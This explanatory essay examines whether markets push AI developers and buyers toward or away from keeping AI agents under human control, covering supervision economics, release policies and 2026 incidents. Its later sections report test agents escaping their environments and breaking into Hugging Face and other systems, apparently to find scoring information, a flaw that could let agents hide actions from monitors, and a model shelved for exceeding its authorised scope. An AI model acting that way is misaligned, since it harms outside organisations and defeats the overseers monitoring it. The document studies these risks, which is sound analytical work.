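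Gwern argues that AI tools that only advise will lose to AI that acts, because buyers want the task done for them. People who ask for directions, for example, would rather not drive at all. In high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within microseconds, a firm that waited for human approval could hardly compete. In 2012, a fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, before its staff could work out what was wrong.

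His other example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players with less skill won by choosing among several programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly prepare openings. A person who rarely makes the decisions also loses the skill to correct them.

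Gwern adds that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run next learns faster than one that can't. Similarly, a clinical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. An agent can also choose to only give advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool.

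Gwern says this last step holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Where a wrong action could do serious damage, buyers can't let the agent learn this by trial and error. Many of Gwern's examples also involve harmless actions inside a computer, and a model that chooses its own training examples can still ask before it spends money. Even trading programs, which act without approval, usually work within tight limits. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects buyers to prefer them "unless they're considerably worse".

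Eric Drexler proposed a different way to get most of the value in a 2019 report on comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded job with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or proposing designs for a bridge, and people choose among the results. A large enough collection of services can do almost anything, including build new services, without any one system pursuing an open-ended goal. Drexler doesn't rule out agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post replies that anyone able to build well-behaved general AI could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents, whether or not the components were tools.

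Drexler's plan also has a more ordinary weakness, which is that someone or something has to connect the services. Suppose one service finds a flight, another pays for it and a third moves the meeting that clashes with it. If a person has to carry the results from one to the next, the buyer pays for that person's time, just as with a check. Software can connect the services without that cost, but the combination then works much like an agent, even though none of its parts does. Bounded services hold up better in work that follows the same steps every time, because a fixed program can connect them and each keeps its own narrow permissions. Developers are nevertheless putting a lot of effort into agents, which If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes to user demand.

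### Selection for autonomy

Autonomous AI could spread even if most managers were wary of it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection will act on AI systems as it does on animals. Selection requires only that systems differ, that new ones resemble old ones, and that some spread more than others. Developers copy the designs that sell, so if companies that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, the designs that need the least supervision will become more common. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues likewise expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all.

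How fast companies that drop human checks gain market share depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose they hold a tenth of a market, and each year their sales grow by 5% relative to everyone else's. After 20 years they would hold about 23% of it. At 50% a year, they would hold 46% after five years. Lost sales therefore shift the market slowly unless unsupervised AI is much more profitable, though managers who copy a successful competitor can speed up the change.

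Hendrycks's argument is weakest where it treats selection as a process people don't control. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years, and buyers who reject agents that exceed their permissions select for agents that stay within them. Regulators can also make unsupervised AI unprofitable. The argument still applies to autonomy that is profitable for the buyer and does harm that the buyer can't see or doesn't bear.

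### Does risk hold buyers back?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk of errors to stop companies from giving up too much control, and their Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes evidence that buyers can be cautious. They collected about 50 examples of machine learning used to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason. Automatic limits can also partly replace human approval. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules halted trading automatically when prices moved too far.

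In the invoice example, their argument holds while the error rate is above 2.5%. Below that rate, the company no longer loses money by dropping the check. But companies also tend to give a reliable agent more important work. If the error rate falls from 2.5% to 0.25% and the agent moves on to payments where a mistake costs $2,000, a $5 check breaks even again. The incentive to keep checking therefore weakens only if reliability improves faster than the stakes rise. On any one task, though, supervision still falls as the agent gets better, and companies don't consider the harm to outsiders when they decide to reduce it.

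A company that stops checking also stops learning how often the agent is wrong. If the agent's weights are frozen, last year's error rate is a reasonable guide as long as the work stays similar, but a continuously trained agent's error rate could drift from 1% to 5% without anyone noticing. The company could catch this cheaply by checking 100 randomly chosen payments a month and investigating when it finds three or more errors. It would have an 88% chance of noticing a rise to 5% in the first month, and an 8% chance of a false alarm in a month when the rate is still 1%. The checks would cost $500 a month, or five cents a payment if the company makes 10,000 a month.

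Sampling works well for common errors, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there are many options between approving everything and checking nothing. It does little about rare disasters, because a sample of 100 payments will almost never include one.

### How much autonomy buyers grant

The best data on what buyers choose are about coding agents, and mostly come from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. At the time, it asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times.

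Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught a danger. In about a third of interruptions, the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

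The longest turns suggest how much autonomy people will give the agent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened slightly. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

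Anthropic also examined about a million actions that Claude took in other companies' products. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. If complex tasks are also riskier, buyers give the least supervision to the tasks that, as the invoice example suggests, need it most. But complex tasks aren't necessarily riskier, Claude itself classified the actions, and customers may have reviewed the work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

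In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual users and small teams to approve Claude Code's actions by default. In "auto mode", a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these reasons: users had been approving 97% of requests, a quarter of sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands through automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

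Careful reviewers might also approve 97% of requests, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic paid for an experiment. A research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

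The classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, so using both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. If each approval cost $5 and each dangerous command that ran cost $200, adding the human check to the classifier would prevent only about $1.14 in losses per command, even if every command were dangerous. The human check adds very little protection, although a click costs far less than $5.

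These results support replacing the human check, but Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that people stop paying attention when they must approve everything. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent tests of Anthropic's claims about attacks by outsiders.

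Less human supervision can mean better control, at least where people supervise badly. Users seem to save their attention for more important decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. However, the developer now decides which actions count as risky, and it trains both the agent and the classifier that checks the agent. Buyers can still choose to approve actions themselves, but most people keep the default.

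Buyers also have a financial reason to want less supervision. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The comparison wasn't randomised, so part of the difference may be because keener programmers are more likely to use auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article on three customers, reports that human approval becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once. The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. Competitors sell the same convenience. Cursor's automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and only about 7% of chats that use it interrupt the user.

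### What happens to review when output grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from a software company with several hundred engineers. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

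Colleagues normally review a pull request before it becomes part of the product. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in output.

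| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than before, but the number of changes no person had looked at rose ninefold. The company produced more code than its staff could read and had machines review the rest. It doesn't seem to have decided that human review was worthless.

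He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers who adopted AI did not have a larger share of their work undone later, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. As in the invoice example, visible errors stayed rare enough for the company to skip much of the checking. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and the researchers say they can't rule out such problems. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new programs, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers. That pressure could still become common, since over 70% of developers in one survey the researchers cite said they used AI daily in 2026, although the survey figure doesn't measure how much of the work goes unchecked.

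### Too costly to switch off

A buyer who has come to depend on a product may keep using it after discovering a serious fault, contrary to what the market argument assumes. Suppose the invoice company still employs its clerks, so switching the agent off for a month would cost $50,000 in overtime. The company would switch it off for any fault it expected to cost more than that. Three years later the clerks have gone, nobody remembers the old procedure, and a month without the agent would cost $2 million. The company would now keep the agent running with a fault it expected to cost $500,000, even though the off switch still works.

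Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, sometimes well before it can replace them. This makes it more expensive to switch the AI off, even if the AI doesn't improve.

The software company studied by He and colleagues came to depend on its AI provider. By the end of the study, its developers relied mainly on Claude Code, and monthly spending on it had risen from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. By the researchers' cautious estimate, AI had raised each developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level, so without it the company would need about 46% more engineers to keep the same pace. It would also have to find people to review the work that AI tools now check.

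Yet the company had been able to change providers. Many of its developers had started with Cursor, which it stopped using in February 2026 while its output kept growing. It had already been using Claude Code for seven months, so the change was gradual, and a sudden loss of access would have been harder. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, advise organisations to test models on their own work and take dependence on providers into account. A buyer with a tested alternative can leave a provider whose product develops a fault, as step 4 of the market argument requires. But if the alternatives have the same fault, the buyer can avoid it only by giving up AI altogether.

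### When institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues apply the argument about companies to whole societies. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Wages make up about 60% of American economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, workers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force. This has given even self-interested rulers a reason to educate people and extend their rights.

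If AI replaces most human work, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people. As wages shrink, companies earn less from serving wage earners. A government that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens' cooperation, and the companies that earn those profits can afford to influence its policies. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment. They describe a milder outcome in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

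People in general could lose influence over where the economy is going even if no AI system disobeyed, every buyer got exactly the tool it wanted, and the market argument held for each product. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions isn't enough.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption matters a lot because if AI stopped improving once it could do half of all jobs, the people doing the rest might become more valuable, and institutions would still need them. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple illustrative model, wages first rise and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Good wages over the next few years would therefore be consistent with AI either stalling or continuing to improve.

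Losing wages also needn't mean losing all income or political power. People could own shares in AI companies or receive money from the government, and they don't legally need a job to vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such income could keep people prosperous, but they doubt that governments that no longer need people's labour will protect their influence. Oil states offer a partial test, because oil money lets a government rely less on its citizens' taxes. Many of them are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that people built while they were needed can apparently survive a large income from elsewhere, although Norway still relies heavily on its people's work and taxes.

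## How developers decide to release, delay or pause a model

A developer decides whether to sell an AI system before buyers decide how closely to supervise it. The developer can release a finished model to everyone, release it to a few customers or with some abilities blocked, or hold it back. It can also stop training an unfinished model. If the market argument is right, a developer will hold back whenever people might lose control of a model, because going ahead would cost more than waiting. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both faced this choice after their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

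### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It is concerned with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of risk. The procedure runs roughly like this:

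1. Staff test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to find out the most it can do.
2. A group of leaders from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has reached a threshold.
3. If it has, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, through misuse or by acting on its own, and the safeguards against each.
4. The group recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards.
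5. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards should be. The people who make the final decision also run the business. The advisory group has to consider what rival models already on the market can do and keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

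Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves more to judgement. A designated staff member approves development and release decisions, and every three to six months the company publishes a report on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. The company says it needs these goals because safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

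How much a delay costs depends on what the developer already sells. Suppose its current model earns *U* a month and the new one would earn *V*. Each month of delay then costs *V* − *U* instead of the whole of *V*, and a delay of *m* months is worth it when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *m* × (*V* − *U*)

where *p* is the cut in the risk of a failure, *L* is the developer's own loss from one, and *c* is the cost of the safety work. The firm in the earlier examples could do work worth $9 billion to it at a cost of $2 billion, with a three-month delay. If its new model would earn $4 billion a month and its current one earns $3 billion, the work and the delay cost $5 billion together, and the firm waits. A firm with as much to lose but nothing on sale would face a cost of $14 billion and wouldn't wait. The first firm wouldn't wait either if a rival's new product cut the earnings of its current model to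 $1.5 billion a month, because the total would rise to $9.5 billion.

Caution therefore costs a developer least when it already has a good product on sale and no rival is about to overtake it. A restricted release also lowers the cost, because the developer earns part of *V* while it finishes the work.

### What the policies allow when rivals are careless

OpenAI's Framework allows the company to adjust the level of safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

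Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI requires an 8, and a rival releases a model with a 3. OpenAI could go down to a 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Two developers with this clause couldn't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because each has to stay above the one it is responding to. But one careless company could lead every developer with the clause to lower its safeguards to just above that company's level, unless the condition about overall risk prevents it.

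That condition restrains OpenAI more for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks, OpenAI's model protects few people by refusing, so removing that refusal adds little risk. But if a rival's agent escapes human control, an escaped OpenAI agent would be no less harmful, and two are probably worse than one. Read strictly, the condition gives OpenAI little room to spend less on control merely because another developer does.

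Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original policy, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable. The new policy drops the general pledge to pause. It has recommendations for the whole industry instead, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally, and a short list of promises that depend on competitors:

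| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions overall, and to delay until it can |
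| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

In the last row, Anthropic commits in writing to Dario Amodei's "race to the top", but only for precautions that would burden it about as much as they burden its competitor, or less. In the first row, it promises to delay when it has a significant lead and would therefore lose few customers by waiting. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close contest where at least one competitor is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments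 related to competitors.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem like the one Askell and colleagues described in 2019. It argues that if it paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and a company that had fallen behind could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments when "competitors are blazing ahead".

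Critics object mostly to the change from an unconditional promise to a conditional one. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, argues that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise in the first place if it had meant one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models", although he prefers that it do so openly rather than quietly.

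Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But every developer, including the careless ones, can say the same about its rivals, and each decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Anthropic sells itself on safety, yet it blamed competition when it gave up its strictest rule. This counts against the market argument, because if competition made control more profitable, the rule should have become easier to keep.

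### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, during OpenAI's tests of how well unreleased models could hack, the agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's real systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information on how the test was scored, which would make the attack a large case of reward hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

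Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were affected and that the earliest tests took place in April, so some of the breaches may have gone unreported for months. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

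In these tests, the organisations that the agents broke into weren't buying anything from the developer. They bore the cost of investigating and repairing their systems, while the developer's customers lost nothing and mostly couldn't have known about the break-ins. In the formula from the section on markets, *h* × *v* × *t* × *D*, the buyers' share of the harm, *h*, was close to zero, so the damage they would hold against the developer was too. Millions of people had tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update by the time it was withdrawn, within days of release, whereas the faulty models in these tests were still inside the developer's own company.

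OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, and that the company runs them in different settings from the ones customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this reason that outside tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo sells such evaluations, but its point about timing still holds, because a buyer who inspects a finished model learns little about what earlier versions did.

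The incidents do support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that small failures give early warning. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every word or piece of a word and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

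OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If that computing cost a hypothetical $1 billion, monitoring would add $200 million, with no benefit visible to customers. Yet on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced these changes, a model in training again reached the internet by using a configuration error.

### Four cases of restraint

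| Case | What stopped | What customers could buy meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and for longer its largest planned run | Its existing products |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Its existing Claude models |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September |
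| OpenAI, October | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI writes that its stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune, work on customer-facing products continued during the pause, so customers had no reason to demand it and little reason to notice it.

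The law could have contributed to the pause. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers that month, and OpenAI matches its practices to California's law and the EU code in a separate document, including the part on loss of control. But OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision. Reputation is a likelier reason, since the break-in was already news and a second one would have looked much worse. OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were more than a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

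OpenAI also had reason to protect itself. Its Framework warns that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk, and that a Critical model might hack OpenAI's infrastructure. Step 3 of the market argument applies here even without customers. A developer whose agents can break into other people's computers has good reason to worry about its own, so part of the possible damage would fall on the company that has to pay to prevent it.

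Conviction is harder for outsiders to judge, but they can partly test OpenAI's by comparing its actions with its written policy. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. The Framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level. By 18 August it had defined stricter requirements and was doing some Astra work under them, while much of the rest was still on hold. Axios found that OpenAI was still rewriting the Framework that month, although the company had said in 2025 that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected organisations two days later. The general version refuses advanced requests about hacking.

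The policy probably slowed OpenAI down, but only for weeks. It could hardly have done much more, because OpenAI writes the standard it must meet to end the halt.

The September pause stopped more work. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents had escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but that it had found no easy way for them to do this without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut the training environments off from the internet and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, so the exercise also protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

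The lawsuit over Hugging Face and the Florida attorney general's request for a court order both came about a week after this pause began, so neither could have caused it. But federal investigators were already looking at the company, and a third escape would have given them, the plaintiffs and the attorney general more evidence. OpenAI probably paused because it feared both another break-in and how regulators and the public would respond to one.

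Outsiders have only partly confirmed that the repairs worked. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the groups hadn't checked the fixes.

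The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the market argument best. Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A business that gave such an agent access to its accounts could suffer the damage itself, notice it and blame OpenAI. Either the fear of losing customers or the prospect of liability would be enough reason to hold the model back. OpenAI also gave up relatively little, because it had begun selling GPT-6 Astra less than a month before. *V* − *U* was therefore only the extra profit from a newer version of the same product.

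None of the four cases involves a developer holding back its only competitive model, which would be a stronger test.

Anthropic described its own pause in a post on 31 August. Here too, the training environments put outsiders and the company's reputation at risk, while customers had little at stake. The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, as 9to5Mac reported. It had made part of its research safer with little or no delay to its next product.

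OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, a bit more than a quarter of the three-month delay in the worked example. A firm with $900 billion to lose could easily afford that, even if it cared only about profit. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will accept a short, expensive interruption to regain control of its models, but much weaker evidence about whether one would accept a delay long enough to lose its place among competitors.

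### Did customers leave?

Revenue reports show no sign that buyers punished OpenAI, but the figures are unreliable. In mid-August, about a month after the break-in, The Business Times put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion, up from just over $20 billion in 2025. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported about $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed. A 75% increase in under seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two reports may measure different things or use figures from different months.

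Advertising is somewhat better documented because the figures come from the company. Annualised ad revenue doubled between the end of August and the holiday season, so advertisers evidently kept buying ads.

Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July, so that figure is too early to show any reaction.

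Investors seem to have been equally calm. Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That report is also unconfirmed.

Growth can hide the sales a developer loses after a break-in. If customers who made up 5% of its revenue left in disgust while demand from the rest grew by 30%, revenue would still rise by 23.5%. Some buyers may have left or bought less than they would have, but any loss was too small to stand out. An executive who looked at the sales figures would have learned that break-ins drew regulators' attention, ran up legal fees and used computing power before they reduced sales.

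An angry OpenAI customer would also have had no clear alternative. Anthropic is OpenAI's closest competitor for business customers, and its models had committed similar breaches. Step 4 of the market argument depends on there being a rival with better control, and outsiders could not tell which company that was. Anthropic had found its breaches by looking for them, so a developer that reported none might only have looked less hard.

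### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes it as a call for a "slower pace" in developing advanced models, made after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of threats to human existence. The market argument leaves out those researchers. A developer competes for scarce staff as well as for customers, and staff can see what happens inside the company. If they leave over weak control, the developer loses scarce labour, which customers can't withhold.

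Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat). President Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing". Evaluators later became part of the voluntary White House accord, but Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

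Zuckerberg's reply in effect defends the market argument. If Meta delays a model when it has a reason to, nobody needs to coordinate. The argument works if each company's reasons include the harm to everyone else, and the break-ins suggest that customers, at least, don't give companies a reason to consider that harm.

In February, months before Amodei's essay, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI has paused alone twice, but its rivals didn't wait for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause and ten days after the essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training.

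A more careful claim would be that a developer can stop alone for a few weeks but expects to lose too much if it stops for many months. That matches the worked example and Gan's finding that slowing down alone achieves little. It is also convenient for a developer to believe. A company that says it would slow down if others did gets some credit for caution without giving anything up, unless it also helps to bring about the agreement it is waiting for.

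The companies have made the most progress on outside evaluation, the one of Amodei's three steps that doesn't slow any of them down. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, notes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. In the terms used earlier, an evaluator adds a little to *c* and almost nothing to *ℓ*, the profit lost to rivals, so a profit-seeking developer would probably offer this concession first.

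### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports the company's admittedly imperfect comparison of these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

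Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, according to NDTV. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may object to them in public without revealing the redacted material. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Evaluators with less access work on narrower questions. Those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

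These terms followed negotiations. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks.

If the evaluators do their job, they weaken one of the main objections to the market argument, which is that buyers, insurers and courts can't see how well a developer controls models in training. The six evaluators work inside the company and can see this. They could also follow a product that keeps training after release. But if a developer released 1,750 checkpoints a year, each evaluator would have almost 300 to review, so they would have to judge the developer's own tests and monitoring rather than each version.

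Developers still choose who evaluates them, and someone has to pay for the evaluations. The CNBC report quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that "the problem, as always, is money." Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, and $200 million is about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Reuters' source reported. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it a reason not to alarm them.

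One safeguard is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance but doesn't have to sell anything. Since April, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers for its risk reports.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and said at the time that it was about to sign contracts with assessors.

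OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI accepted them voluntarily. But he argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the accord requires less than Altman promised.

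An evaluator who finds a serious problem can publish the finding or recommend that the company delay the release. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so it also decides whether to release them.
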